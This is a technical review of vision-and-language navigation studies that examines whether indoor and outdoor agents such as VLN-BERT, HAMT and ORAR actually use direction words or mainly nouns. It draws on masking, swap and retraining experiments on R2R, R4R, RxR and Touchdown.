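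*Airbert*'s additional training data may have made turn words even less useful. *Airbert* assembled artificial routes from photographs in Airbnb listings and wrote instructions for them by inserting phrases from the captions into sentence templates taken from R2R. The agent might be told to leave the guest room and turn left, but the photographs come from separate rooms with no recorded path between them, so "left" cannot correspond to anything in the images. Training on millions of such pairs would encourage an agent to learn the nouns and disregard the turns. *Airbert* does not examine this possibility.

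In one of its experiments, AirBert trained on R2R instructions from only a single building and still succeeded in 50% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 22% for VLN-BERT under the same conditions. The two agents had equally little practice in following real turns, so the difference must come from what AirBert had already learned from captions, which was mostly about rooms, objects and their order.

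Finally, R2R rewards an agent for identifying the endpoint. VLN-BERT was trained to rank routes that end within 3 metres of the goal above routes that don't, regardless of how they get there. R2R's reference routes are also shortest paths, which greatly reduces the number of routes an agent has to consider. Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021) show in *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* that with four to six hops per route, roughly 280 to 4,750 routes are possible from a starting point, but there is almost always just one shortest path to any given panorama. An agent that knows the map therefore only has to choose one of about 117 destinations, and that choice determines the turns.

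Zhou and colleagues built a ranker on this principle from two simple recurrent networks, one for the instruction and one for the route, without VLN-BERT's pretraining on web images. For each possible destination, it scored the shortest path from the start, then added the scores of all destinations within 3 metres of one another, since stopping at any of them would count as a success. It reached 74% in unseen buildings with a complete map and 73% after exploring about 40 panoramas, compared with 59% for VLN-BERT on its own. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gain comes from restricting the routes and how much from adding the neighbouring scores, but both exploit the way R2R defines its task.

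Zhou and colleagues argue that people naturally describe the shortest route when they guide someone, so an agent is right to expect it. They therefore do not regard the dataset's shortest-path rule as a flaw. The rule is reasonable for an agent whose only purpose is to arrive, but it is a problem for a test of whether agents understand directions, because "left" adds no information once the agent has identified the destination.

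### Longer routes and a score for following them

Jain and colleagues had tried to address this problem in 2019 with Room-for-Room (R4R), a dataset built from R2R. According to Zhou and colleagues, it joins two R2R routes end to end, with a connecting path where necessary, and combines their instructions. The combined route is not always the shortest way from start to goal, so an agent that goes straight to the goal will miss part of what the instruction describes. R4R's unseen validation split has 45,162 instructions, about nineteen times as many as R2R's.

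The dataset came with a new metric, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). CLS measures how much of the reference route the agent's path covers, adjusted for the path's length. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) explains that it was introduced because an agent can get a high SPL by finding the right target without following the instruction. CLS remains in use, for example in *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025).

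The R4R results that Zhou and colleagues list show why a second measure was necessary. Training rewarded one version of Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, a step-by-step agent, for reaching the goal and the other for staying close to the described route.

| Training reward | Success rate, unseen (%) | CLS, unseen | Average path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 29 | 0.20 | 32.5 |
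| Following the route | 26 | 0.35 | 28.5 |

The goal-oriented version has a slightly higher success rate, but the version trained to follow the route has a much higher CLS. Comparing them on success rate alone would therefore have ranked the agent that followed the route less closely as the better one.

R4R makes it harder to succeed by identifying only the final destination, but it doesn't force an agent to use turn words. Zhou and colleagues found that an average R4R route of about 12 steps breaks down into only 3.3 shortest paths. They adapted their ranker to choose these paths in sequence. In unseen buildings, it reached a CLS of 0.61 and a success rate of 36%, ahead of every earlier agent they list, although it had the advantage of a complete map. An agent could in principle cover an R4R route without using "left" or "right", by finding the landmarks named in the instructions in the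 right order and taking the shortest path from each to the next.

RxR's human-written instructions also leave some room for agents to succeed from nouns alone. Its routes have about 0.25 shortest pieces per step by Zhou and colleagues' count, compared with 0.79 for random routes in the same buildings. Hahn and colleagues tested the rankers only on R2R and scored only success, so it is unknown whether the rankers would have ignored turn words on either dataset.

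### Whether the list of routes already reflected the turn words

All of these explanations assume that the ranker could choose between routes with different turns. Whether it could depends on how the candidate routes were generated. *Airbert* reports that EnvDrop ran the beam search for VLN-BERT. EnvDrop received the complete instruction, and Majumdar and colleagues state that the resulting routes are "conditioned on the instructions". AirBert chooses from 30 routes generated in the same way.

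The direction words may therefore have had their effect before the ranker chose a route. In the piano example, EnvDrop would have favoured routes that turn left at the piano, and routes that turn right might never have reached the list. Hiding "left" from VLN-BERT would then change little, since most of the remaining routes turn left anyway. Swapping "left" for "right" would also change little if no route on the list fitted the new instruction, even for a ranker that understood "right" perfectly.

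This is an inference that neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Hahn and colleagues state. It assumes that Hahn and colleagues used lists generated from the original instructions. They say they kept all other variables unchanged, but they don't say whether they reran the search with masked or swapped text.

Much of the system's success certainly comes from the search. EnvDrop's first choice succeeds in 52.36% of episodes, and the published VLN-BERT raises this to 59.26% by choosing again from the same list of paths. The copy that Hahn and colleagues tested reached 55.90%, only 3.5 points more than EnvDrop. Masking words only for the ranker could therefore leave most of the system's use of language unaffected.

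The same lists may also have shaped what VLN-BERT learned. The four routes in each of its training examples came from the same kind of search. If all four tended to match the turn words, those words would rarely have helped distinguish the successful route, and training would have done little to teach VLN-BERT to use them.

A preselected list would also inflate the single-input scores. Without any language, VLN-BERT still chose among routes that EnvDrop had found using the instruction, so part of its 30.23% may reflect EnvDrop's use of the instruction. The natural baseline is a random pick from the list, but Majumdar and colleagues do not report its success rate. More than 99% of the lists contain at least one route that reaches the goal, so a random pick from full lists of 30 would succeed at least 3.3% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because neighbouring panoramas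 are close together and several routes on a list can end within 3 metres of the goal. Majumdar and colleagues also found that VLN-BERT without pretraining reached only 30.52% with the full instruction, almost the same as the pretrained model without any language. Success of around 30% may therefore require little more than the list and some information about what a typical route looks like.

The evidence also suggests that the lists are only part of the explanation. They must be fairly varied, since they nearly always include a successful route even though EnvDrop's first choice fails in almost half of all episodes. The standard VLN-BERT lost nothing in the swap test, but one version that Hahn and colleagues trained differently lost 3.19 points with the same kind of list. That drop would be unlikely if the lists never contained a route with different turns.

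*Airbert* tested rankers without the lists. It fixed the correct route and had each ranker pick the true instruction from eleven, ten of which contained deliberate errors. The table shows how often the rankers succeeded in unseen buildings.

| Error in the ten false instructions | VLN-BERT (%) | AirBert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases replaced by others | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| Noun phrases exchanged within the instruction | 52.3 | 61.1 |
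| "Left" and "right" switched | 45.3 | 49.8 |

*Airbert* puts random guessing at 9.1%, or one in eleven, but this baseline is probably too low. An instruction with two direction words can be switched in only three ways, and one with a single direction word in only one way, so ten false versions would have to include duplicates. A ranker that gave each distinct version an equal chance of the highest score would then pick the true one in 25% or 50% of cases. The two rankers' scores of 45.3% and 49.8% are far above 9.1%, but because *Airbert* does not say how it obtained ten versions, they could mean modest sensitivity to direction words or almost none. Both rankers still had more trouble with wrong directions than with wrong nouns.

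Generating the lists again from the swapped instructions would show whether the complete system follows "left" and "right", and adding a route with the opposite turn to each list would test the ranker separately. Another option is to search for routes without using the instruction. *Airbert* did this for training in one experiment, replacing EnvDrop's routes with shortest paths between random positions. Success fell by about two points for VLN-BERT and about three for AirBert, so it is feasible to train rankers on lists generated without the turn words. The method of Zhou and colleagues goes further by scoring the shortest path to every panorama in the building when it has a complete map. No published masking test covers either kind of ranker.

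## Step-by-step agents: mixed reliance on objects and directions

The two step-by-step agents that Hahn and colleagues tested did not rely on nouns alone. Swapping "left" and "right" in the same R2R episodes lowered the success rate of Recurrent VLN-BERT by 16 points and that of PREVALENT by 10, but hardly changed the success rates of the path-ranking agents.

### What nouns and turn words were worth

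The success rates in the table come from Hahn and colleagues, who tested PREVALENT on fewer token sets. The drops are calculated from those rates.

| Instruction | Words hidden | Recurrent VLN-BERT success (%) | Drop | Drop per word | PREVALENT success (%) | Drop | Drop per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 62.75 | | | 58.02 | | |
| Nouns masked | 8.2 | 43.93 | 18.82 | 2.29 | 43.24 | 14.78 | 1.80 |
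| Objects masked | 2.9 | 54.63 | 8.12 | 2.76 | 49.38 | 8.64 | 2.94 |
| Verbs masked | 3.5 | 58.02 | 4.73 | 1.34 | | | |
| Adjectives masked | 1.5 | 59.17 | 3.58 | 2.44 | | | |
| Numbers masked | 0.3 | 62.91 | −0.16 | −0.54 | | | |
| Spatial words masked | 3.8 | 49.64 | 13.11 | 3.43 | 50.52 | 7.50 | 1.96 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 2.1 | 54.66 | 8.09 | 3.94 | 51.60 | 6.42 | 3.12 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 0 | 46.70 | 16.05 | | 47.87 | 10.15 | |

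Hiding the nouns still hurts performance the most, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to the number of nouns. Per hidden word, though, turn words matter more. Each hidden "left" or "right" lowers Recurrent VLN-BERT's success by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for each hidden noun. PREVALENT shows the same order, although hiding an object name lowers its success almost as much as hiding a turn word.

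When the hidden token sets are similar in size, Recurrent VLN-BERT still depends most on spatial words. Hiding three or four words lowers its success by 4.7 points if they are verbs, 8.1 if they are objects and 13.1 if they are spatial words. PREVALENT, by contrast, loses more without objects (8.6 points) than without the larger set of spatial words (7.5 points). Most of its spatial loss comes from "left" and "right". The other eleven spatial words, such as "past" and "between", add only one point to that loss, compared with five for Recurrent VLN-BERT.

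An incorrect turn word also did more harm than a missing one. Recurrent VLN-BERT's performance dropped twice as much in the swap test as under left-right masking, and PREVALENT's dropped about one and a half times as much, as one would expect of agents that act on these words. But they don't act on them consistently. After the swap, Recurrent VLN-BERT still succeeded about three quarters as often as before, and PREVALENT more than four fifths as often. An agent that followed every turn word would probably have failed far more often, so these agents must often have followed the landmarks or the layout of the building when they conflicted with the turn word.

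Some of the losses may have little to do with what the words mean. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost several points when either verbs or adjectives were masked, while VLN-BERT lost 0.13. Hahn and colleagues point out that a step-by-step agent is prone to cascading errors, which compound any drop in performance. They had no random-masking control, so their figures don't show whether a loss comes from this general fragility or from the agent's use of a particular kind of word.

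### Six indoor agents against a random control

Zhu and colleagues ran that control, and the 2022 version of their study covers nine agents on three datasets. The four on R2R are EnvDrop, Recurrent VLN-BERT, PREVALENT and FAST, the last of which can return to an earlier point if its current route looks poor. The two on the English part of RxR are CLIP-ViL, which is EnvDrop with image features from the pretrained model CLIP, and HAMT, a transformer that takes the whole journey so far as input. The other three, RCONCAT, ARC and VLN-Transformer, navigate city streets in the Touchdown dataset.

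For all six indoor agents, hiding object words lowered success more than hiding the same number of random words. The same was true of direction words, so these agents use both. The agents tested on RxR were more sensitive to missing direction words than those tested on R2R. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to RxR's indirect routes, where an agent can't work out the turns from the goal alone. That is plausible, but they tested different agents on the two datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

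Their test of number words is less informative. They conclude that the transformers HAMT and VLN-Transformer can count to some extent, because wrong numbers hurt both more than random masks did. VLN-Transformer's success rate, for instance, fell by 11% in relative terms with wrong numbers and by 6% with random masks. But it completed only 16% of about 1,000 routes to begin with, and the standard error of that rate is about 7% of its value, which is larger than the gap between the two drops.

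### Two starting scores for Recurrent VLN-BERT

On the same unseen split, Recurrent VLN-BERT has a baseline score of 62.75% in the study by Hahn and colleagues and 53.30% in the one by Zhu and colleagues. Hong and colleagues, who built the agent, reported 63% for the version initialized with PREVALENT's weights, 59% for the version initialized with those of OSCAR, a general image-and-text model, and 50% for the version without pretraining. The higher baseline fits the PREVALENT version, but the lower one fits none of the three.

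The training data may explain the lower score. Hong and colleagues trained the agent on R2R's instructions mixed with machine-generated ones from PREVALENT, whereas Zhu and colleagues write that they trained each agent "on the original train set". If Zhu and colleagues left out the generated instructions, a lower score would be unsurprising. They don't comment on the gap, though, and their scores for EnvDrop and PREVALENT are only one or two points below the published ones.

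The gap has little effect on the main comparison. Hiding 5.8 object words per instruction lowered the weaker copy's success by 21%, or about 11 points, which is 1.9 points per word. Hahn and colleagues' result for nouns works out to 2.3 points per word. For PREVALENT, the two studies give 2.0 and 1.8 points per word.

### Object words and the objects in the images

An agent may depend on the word "piano" without connecting it to the piano in front of it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues altered the images without changing the instructions. They hid objects by filling the annotated box around each one with the average colour of its surroundings. Separately, they mirrored some of the panoramas, so that things on the left appeared on the right. The table gives the relative change in success in unseen buildings, and the last column shows the result of hiding the object words.

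| Agent | Intact success (%) | Panoramas mirrored | All visible objects hidden | Mentioned objects hidden | Equally many random objects hidden | Object words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop (R2R) | 49.77 | −41% | −34% | −10% | −8% | −36% |
| FAST (R2R) | 63.90 | −30% | −67% | −24% | −19% | −38% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (R2R) | 53.30 | −48% | −37% | −5% | −3% | −21% |
| PREVALENT (R2R) | 57.13 | −59% | −47% | −13% | −11% | −20% |
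| CLIP-ViL (RxR) | 40.21 | −36% | −30% | −19% | −16% | −48% |
| HAMT (RxR) | 52.52 | −47% | −43% | −23% | −20% | −32% |

For every agent, hiding the objects that an instruction mentions was only two to five percentage points worse than hiding the same number of random objects. Hiding the words for those objects did more harm in all six cases, and more than three times as much for EnvDrop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents depend more on the text than on the images, and they doubt that the agents reliably link object words to the right objects.

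There are other possible explanations. The boxes cover objects, but Zhu and colleagues count every noun as an object word, so the text test also removes words like "hallway" and "kitchen" that have no box to hide. A kitchen with its fridge hidden still looks like a kitchen, and the agents receive features that describe a whole view. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, the transformer agents did worse with wrong object words than with masked ones, which suggests they do look for something in the images that fits the word.

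Zhu and colleagues take the large losses with mirrored panoramas as confirmation that indoor agents understand directions. This is weaker evidence than the swap test, because an agent that ignores "left" and heads for the piano will also go wrong if the mirrored image puts the piano on the wrong side.

### Outdoor agents

On Touchdown, agents rely much more on directions than on objects. Hiding the six direction words lowered task completion much more than hiding random words did. ARC's completion rate fell by 90%, from about one route in seven to almost none. Hiding object words lowered task completion less than hiding the same number of random words.

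That comparison doesn't mean object words are worthless to these agents, because the random masks sometimes hide a direction word. Touchdown instructions average 91 words, including 15.7 object words and 6.2 direction words, so a control that hides 15.7 random words hides about one direction word. These agents depend so strongly on directions that losing one such word could explain why they did worse in the control.

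Schumann and Riezler provide firmer evidence about objects because they both trained and tested their outdoor agent, ORAR, on masked instructions. An agent that never saw object words did almost as well as one that had them in both training and testing. This was true both in the part of Manhattan used for training and in a separate part that ORAR had not seen.

Without direction words, ORAR's task completion fell significantly but remained high, probably because ORAR, unlike ARC, was trained on instructions with such gaps. In a masked instruction such as "Keep moving □, turn □ at the next intersection and □ just after the wall," an agent can learn from training that the first gap means going on and the last one means stopping. The word "turn" before the middle gap still shows that a turn is due, so the agent only has to guess its direction or infer it from the rest of the text. ORAR is also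 a stronger agent than ARC, with 29% task completion on the ordinary test compared with 14%, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Schumann and Riezler also found that outdoor agents can perform fairly well with turn words and no images. At every step, ORAR receives the number of streets leaving its current position, so it can recognize intersections. The table shows how this number and the images affected task completion in the unseen part of the city. The second dataset, map2seq, covers the same streets, but its writers described routes they saw on a map.

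| ORAR's input | Touchdown (%) | map2seq (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images and number of streets | 14.9 | 30.3 |
| Number of streets only | 9.5 | 30.5 |
| Images only | 4.3 | 7.1 |

Images did help on Touchdown, but mainly with the first step. A Touchdown route starts with the agent facing a random direction, and the instruction describes what it should see once it has turned the right way. Schumann and Riezler isolated the later turns by giving ORAR the correct first heading and stopping point. In the unseen area, ORAR completed 58% of the routes without images and 46% or 52% with them, depending on the type of image features. In the familiar area, the version without images was the worst of the three. Hu and colleagues had similarly found in 2019 that images helped their indoor agents only in buildings the agents knew from training.

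### Testing one decision at a time

All of these tests score whole episodes, in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In the first version of their study, from 2021, Zhu and colleagues hid a few direction words at different points in the instruction and found that the agents did worst when the gap came at the start. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, argue that such compounding can distort estimates of how much a kind of word matters. They therefore tested single decisions:

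1. Take an English RxR instruction from the unseen split. The dataset records where its author was while saying each word.
2. Cut off the route at some panorama, and cut off the instruction at the same point.
3. Add a short sentence that calls for one skill, such as "Turn right and walk forward."
4. Lead the agent along the shortened route, ignoring its own choices.
5. At the last panorama, record the probability it gives to stopping and to each neighbouring panorama, with and without the added sentence.

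For turns, Yang and colleagues kept only panoramas with at least one neighbour in the named direction and two elsewhere, so every turn test takes place at a fork in the route. They examined HAMT in detail.

HAMT assigned stopping a probability of 0.65 when the shortened instruction had no added sentence. Adding one such as "This is your destination" raised the probability to 0.72. Both are far above the probability of stopping when the instruction continued for one more step.

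**Turning.** A turn sentence raised the probability of moving in the named direction by 0.38 for left, 0.44 for right, 0.43 for back left and 0.48 for back right. The increase was only 0.16 for straight ahead and for straight back, but these directions cover much narrower angles. Some probability remained on forward moves whichever direction the sentence named. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training routes, where about a third of all moves change the heading by less than 15 degrees.

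In 839 episodes, the added sentence told HAMT to walk towards an object no more than 3 metres away, such as a chair or a table. This raised the probability that it moved in a direction within 15 degrees of the object by only 0.07. An artificial agent that always favours going forward made a similar pattern of errors, so HAMT may have gone forward when it was unsure where the object was.

Telling HAMT to walk towards a room one move away brought it, on average, about a quarter of a metre closer to the room than it would otherwise have been. When the room was several moves away, the instruction had little or no effect.

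Yang and colleagues then compared three agents using a single score for each skill:

$$\text{Score}(f,s) = \frac{1}{|E_s|}\sum_{e \in E_s}\ \sum_{a \in N_e} P_f(a)$$

Here $E_s$ is the set of test episodes for skill $s$, $N_e$ is the set of correct actions in episode $e$, and $P_f(a)$ is the probability that agent $f$ gives to action $a$ after reading the added sentence. The score is the average probability of a correct action, which the table shows as a percentage.

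| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.65 | 27.14 | 11.06 | 23.64 |
| EnvDrop with CLIP features | 66.76 | 27.45 | 12.83 | 26.82 |
| HAMT | 71.65 | 43.74 | 12.00 | 26.63 |

The columns are not directly comparable because chance accuracy differs between skills. Within each column, HAMT is much better at turning than the other two agents but no better at finding objects. Its overall advantage on RxR therefore comes more from following turns and stopping than from matching nouns.

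HAMT lost 32% when Zhu and colleagues hid the object words, which seems to conflict with the weak object result. But it lost little more when they hid the mentioned objects in the images than when they hid random ones. Both findings would make sense if HAMT used nouns mainly to recognize the kind of place it was in, or to track how much of the instruction it had completed, though neither study tested this.

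### Why the results differ

FAST offers some indirect support for the view of Hahn and colleagues that path-ranking agents can ignore turn words because they see the whole route in advance. FAST moves step by step but can backtrack, so it sees more of the alternatives than the other R2R agents do. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, its performance fell the least of the four R2R agents when panoramas were mirrored and by far the most when all visible objects were hidden. Both results would make sense if seeing more of the building made objects more useful and turns less so, but the ability to undo a wrong turn would also explain the first.

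The datasets help explain the contrast between indoor and outdoor agents. In Touchdown, an agent can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop, so four of the six direction words correspond directly to actions, unlike in R2R or RxR. City streets also look more alike than the rooms of a house, and the number of streets at an intersection is easier to use than the colour of a shop front.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that poor visual features make the outdoor agents neglect objects, because all three agents use a small image network, ResNet-18. The evidence for this is mixed. When Schumann and Riezler used features from the larger ResNet-50, ORAR chose turns better in the familiar area but worse in the unseen one. Indoors, stronger CLIP features raised EnvDrop's success on R2R from 50% to 56%, but hiding all visible objects still reduced its success by 34%. In the single-decision tests by Yang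 and colleagues, switching to CLIP features improved EnvDrop's object score by less than two points.

Route length also affects how much the success rate drops when words are hidden. Suppose an agent has to get every move right and hiding some words lowers its accuracy from 95% to 90% per move. On an R2R route of five moves, its success rate falls from $0.95^5 = 77\%$ to $0.90^5 = 59\%$. On a Touchdown route of 34 panoramas, a fall in accuracy from just 99% to 98% per move reduces success from 71% to 50%. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the true effect is smaller, but ARC's loss of 90% doesn't mean that each of its decisions depends on direction words far more than an indoor agent's does.

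## Retraining VLN-BERT to use spatial words

After finding that VLN-BERT ignored turn words, Hahn and colleagues changed its training in three ways to make it use them, then repeated the masking and swap tests. Their best version reached the goal in 60.62% of unseen episodes, up from 55.90%. It also lost 3.19 points in the swap test, which had not hurt the standard version. But most of its improvement seems to come from better use of nouns.

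### VLN-BERT's usual training

Majumdar and colleagues train VLN-BERT in four stages, counting fine-tuning as the last. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

| Stage | Training data | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language | Wikipedia and a collection of books | hidden words; whether one sentence follows another |
| 2. Visual grounding | 3.3 million captioned web images | hidden words; the kind of object in hidden image regions; whether a caption fits its image |
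| 3. Action grounding | R2R routes with their instructions | hidden words; the kind of object in hidden image regions |
| 4. Fine-tuning | R2R instructions, each with one successful and three failed routes | which route succeeds |

The model can learn to link turn words to movement only in stages 3 and 4, because the captions in stage 2 describe single pictures. In stage 3, it might receive "turn □ at the piano" along with images from the correct route. It can use the angles in its visual input to work out that the missing word is "left". This stage lasts 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Adding it to the two earlier stages raised success from 49.64% to 59.26%, though Majumdar and colleagues did not test which words were responsible.

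In stage 4, which lasts 20 epochs, the model gives each route $\tau$ a score $f(\tau, x)$ for the instruction $x$. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(\tau^+,\,x)}}{e^{f(\tau^+,\,x)} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{f(\tau_k^-,\,x)}},$$

where $\tau^+$ is the successful route and $\tau_1^-$ to $\tau_3^-$ are the failed ones. The loss falls as the successful route's score rises above the others, regardless of which words produce the difference. If none of the failed routes passes a piano, the word "piano" is enough.

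Hahn and colleagues did not change stages 1 or 2. They trained every version from the same stage 2 weights, with the same random seeds, settings and hardware.

### Shuffled routes as hard wrong answers

In stage 4, Hahn and colleagues also use shuffled routes as wrong answers, an idea they took from *Airbert*. They copy the correct route and change the order of its images. For the instruction "Walk down the hallway, turn left at the piano and stop by the second door", a shuffled copy might show the door first, then the piano, then the hallway. The model has to score the original above its shuffled copies, which are included in the loss's sum alongside the failed routes.

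A route and its shuffled copy contain the same objects, so a model can't tell them apart just by checking whether each noun appears somewhere. It also has to consider order, and Hahn and colleagues hoped this would make it rely more on spatial information.

However, the connection is loose. A model can recognize the correct route without using "left" by finding the hallway, the piano and the door in the order the instruction names them. It might not even need the instruction, because neighbouring panoramas overlap, whereas a shuffled route jumps from place to place. The model would need "left" if a wrong route showed the same objects in the same order but turned right at the piano, but shuffling doesn't produce such routes.

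Shuffled routes are more useful wrong answers than the failed routes that the usual search produces. When *Airbert* added two more ordinary failed routes to each of VLN-BERT's training examples, success in unseen buildings barely changed, from 59.26% to 59.11%. Adding two shuffled routes instead raised it to 61.98%. *Airbert* also tried false instructions, made by hiding key words and filling the gaps with a pretrained model, and reached 61.63%. The difficulty of the wrong answers therefore seems to matter more than their number. *Airbert* did not run a masking test on any of these versions.

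### A loss for spatial words

The spatial language loss extends stage 3 by ten epochs. During these epochs, Hahn and colleagues mask every spatial or directional word in the instruction, but no other words and no part of the images. The piano instruction becomes "Walk □ the hallway, turn □ at the piano and stop by the second door," and the model has to predict "down" and "left". Stage 4 then follows as usual.

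They reason that spatial words are rare, so the model gets little practice with them in the ordinary version of stage 3, which masks a random 15% of words. Over 50 epochs, the model would predict each "left" or "right" about 7.5 times, and the additional epochs add ten more.

Nouns more likely have an advantage over turn words in VLN-BERT because stage 2 captions name millions of objects than because the model sees too few examples of turn words. R2R's roughly 14,000 training instructions contain about 29,000 instances of "left" and "right". Majumdar and colleagues count only 105 instances of "statue", yet VLN-BERT matched that word to the correct image region in one of their examples.

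The new loss is promising mainly because it makes the model use the route to predict missing words. The text around "turn □" rarely reveals the masked word, so the model has to rely on the angles in its visual input. Masking all the spatial words at once also removes hints from elsewhere in the instruction. However, only a little over half of the masked words are "left" or "right", and many of the others are easy to guess without an image, such as "down" in "walk □ the hallway".

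Stage 4 may also fail to use what the model has learned. Predicting "left" from a route that turns left is a different task from rejecting a route that turns right because the instruction says "left". The failed routes may offer little practice at the second task, since the search that found them already used the instruction.

### Generated instructions with many turns and few objects

The third change adds training text that contains almost no objects to match. Hahn and colleagues sampled new pairs of start and goal positions in the training buildings and computed the shortest path between them. They kept paths of six to nine hops that were not already in R2R, then turned each path into an instruction using fixed rules:

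| Feature of the path | Phrase |
|---|---|
| The heading changes by more than 120° | "turn around" |
| The heading changes by more than 30° but no more than 120° | "turn left" or "turn right" |
| No turn is necessary | "go straight", "go forward" or "continue straight", with a distance in metres |
| The path climbs or descends stairs | "go up the stairs" or "go down the stairs" |
| The path ends | "stop" or "wait here" |

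One generated instruction is "Go forward and walk 3 meters. Turn right, and walk one meter. Stop." The rules need only the path's coordinates, so the method requires no human writers or separate language model. Hahn and colleagues generated about 6,000 instructions and added them to R2R's own. They kept the human instructions because every object would be new to a model trained without nouns when it was tested.

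An instruction like this one names no objects for a model to match. But Hahn and colleagues used the new text only in stage 3, where the model filled in hidden words and never had to choose a route from such an instruction. Many of the hidden words, such as "and" or "meters", would also have been easy to guess from the repetitive phrasing. In stage 4, the model went back to human instructions full of objects. Hahn and colleagues write that these came from RxR, but they probably meant R2R.

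### Success after retraining

The table gives the results with complete instructions. Navigation error is the average distance between the agent's final position and the goal. SPL here counts only the chosen route, not the search for candidates.

| Training | Success, seen (%) | SPL, seen | Error, seen (m) | Success, unseen (%) | SPL, unseen | Error, unseen (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.67 | 0.631 | 4.11 | 55.90 | 0.516 | 4.67 |
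| Shuffling | 66.08 | 0.621 | 4.28 | 59.00 | 0.544 | 4.52 |
| Shuffling and spatial language loss | 64.90 | 0.611 | 4.35 | 60.62 | 0.561 | 4.15 |
| Generated instructions | 68.04 | 0.639 | 3.83 | 54.53 | 0.500 | 4.72 |

Shuffling raised success in unseen buildings by 3.10 points, and the spatial language loss raised it by another 1.62. Both versions did slightly worse than the standard one in the buildings used for training. The generated instructions instead raised success by 1.37 points in seen buildings and lowered it by the same amount in unseen ones. This would make sense if the model had overfit to its training buildings, since all the new routes came from them.

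The next table shows the results of the masking and swap tests in unseen buildings. It gives the retrained versions' success rates, with the drop in parentheses, and repeats only the drop for the standard version.

| Instruction or input | Standard, drop | Shuffling | Shuffling and spatial language loss | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 59.00 | 60.62 | 54.53 |
| Nouns masked | 12.22 | 45.76 (13.24) | 43.34 (17.28) | 40.27 (14.26) |
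| Objects masked | 5.50 | 52.96 (6.04) | 52.36 (8.26) | 46.87 (7.66) |
| Verbs masked | 0.13 | 58.96 (0.04) | 43.34 (17.28) | 53.64 (0.89) |
| Adjectives masked | 0.13 | 58.66 (0.34) | 60.41 (0.21) | 53.64 (0.89) |
| Numbers masked | −0.04 | 58.83 (0.17) | 60.54 (0.08) | 55.98 (−1.45) |
| Spatial words masked | 0.26 | 57.26 (1.74) | 59.00 (1.62) | 54.07 (0.46) |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 0.34 | 58.24 (0.76) | 60.41 (0.21) | 54.45 (0.08) |
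| "Left" and "right" swapped | −0.17 | 56.41 (2.59) | 57.43 (3.19) | 53.98 (0.55) |
| All words masked | 25.67 | 28.99 (30.01) | 31.89 (28.73) | 25.71 (28.82) |
| All images masked | 29.38 | 18.86 (40.14) | 21.41 (39.21) | 13.96 (40.57) |

### Whether the model now uses turn words

The swap test is the best evidence that retraining makes VLN-BERT use spatial words, at least to some extent. When "left" and "right" were swapped, the version with both methods succeeded in a net 75 fewer of the 2,349 episodes, while the standard version succeeded in four more. The drop of 3.19 percentage points is a little over twice its unpaired standard error. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the two methods together encourage the model to use spatial information.

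However, shuffling alone accounted for 61 of the episodes lost in the swap test. The spatial language loss, the method aimed directly at spatial words, added only 14, too few to distinguish from chance. The total effect is also small compared with the 16 points that Recurrent VLN-BERT lost, although a ranker's candidate list may not always contain a route that fits the swapped instruction.

Shuffling may not reliably have this effect either. AirBert's standard training includes shuffled routes, yet swapping "left" and "right" lowered its success by only 0.42 points. The arbitrary turn words in its Airbnb instructions may have cancelled any benefit from shuffling, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

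Masking "left" and "right" had almost no effect on the version with both methods. It succeeded in five fewer episodes, compared with eight fewer for the standard version. The swap test may have given a different result because a wrong word counts against the correct route, while a blank fits any turn. The ten additional epochs may have made blanks even less harmful by teaching the model to fill in missing turn words from whatever route it was shown. If so, the retrained ranker can detect a contradiction between a turn word and a route, but it can usually choose correctly without the word.

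Better use of turn words can't explain the higher success rate, because the version with both methods still beat the standard one by 4.85 points (60.41% against 55.56%) when "left" and "right" were masked. That lead was slightly larger than with complete instructions. With nouns masked, the version with both methods had no advantage (43.34% against 43.68%).

Retraining with both methods made VLN-BERT more accurate but also more dependent on nouns. The drop in success from masking nouns rose from 12.22 to 17.28 points. Some increase would be natural in a model with more successes to lose, but the share of the instruction's benefit that came from nouns also rose. The complete instruction added 28.7 points to this model's success compared with no instruction, and masking the nouns removed 60% of that gain, compared with 48% for the standard version and 44% for the version retrained with shuffling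 alone.

Learning the order of landmarks could account for much of this. A model that has learned to place the hallway before the piano and the piano before the door can extract more information from the same nouns, and shuffled routes reward that skill. Swapping nouns within the instructions would test this explanation, but Hahn and colleagues did not include such a test.

The version trained on generated instructions shows no clear sign of having learned to use turns, since the swap lowered its success by only 0.55 points. Masking objects lowered it by 7.66 points. Hahn and colleagues write that success changed by less than 1% for every kind of word except nouns, but masking numbers raised it by 1.45 points. This increase may be a side effect of the generated instructions, in which numbers are distances. People describing R2R routes also use numbers to count things, as in "3 tables", so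 the model may have learned a meaning that misled it on human instructions.

Without images, all three retrained versions did much worse than the standard one. Hahn and colleagues do not discuss this result. The retrained models may have become less able to guess a plausible route from the remaining input, which would be desirable. But completely masked images are unlike anything in their training, and this unfamiliar input may also have lowered their scores.

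### Single runs and inconsistent figures

Hahn and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their baseline scored 3.36 points below the published VLN-BERT, a gap they attribute to hardware and drivers. If such details can change the success rate by more than three points, a gain of 1.62 points between two single runs is weak evidence that the spatial language loss helps. Using the same random seed doesn't solve the problem, because runs that differ in data or number of epochs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the loss.

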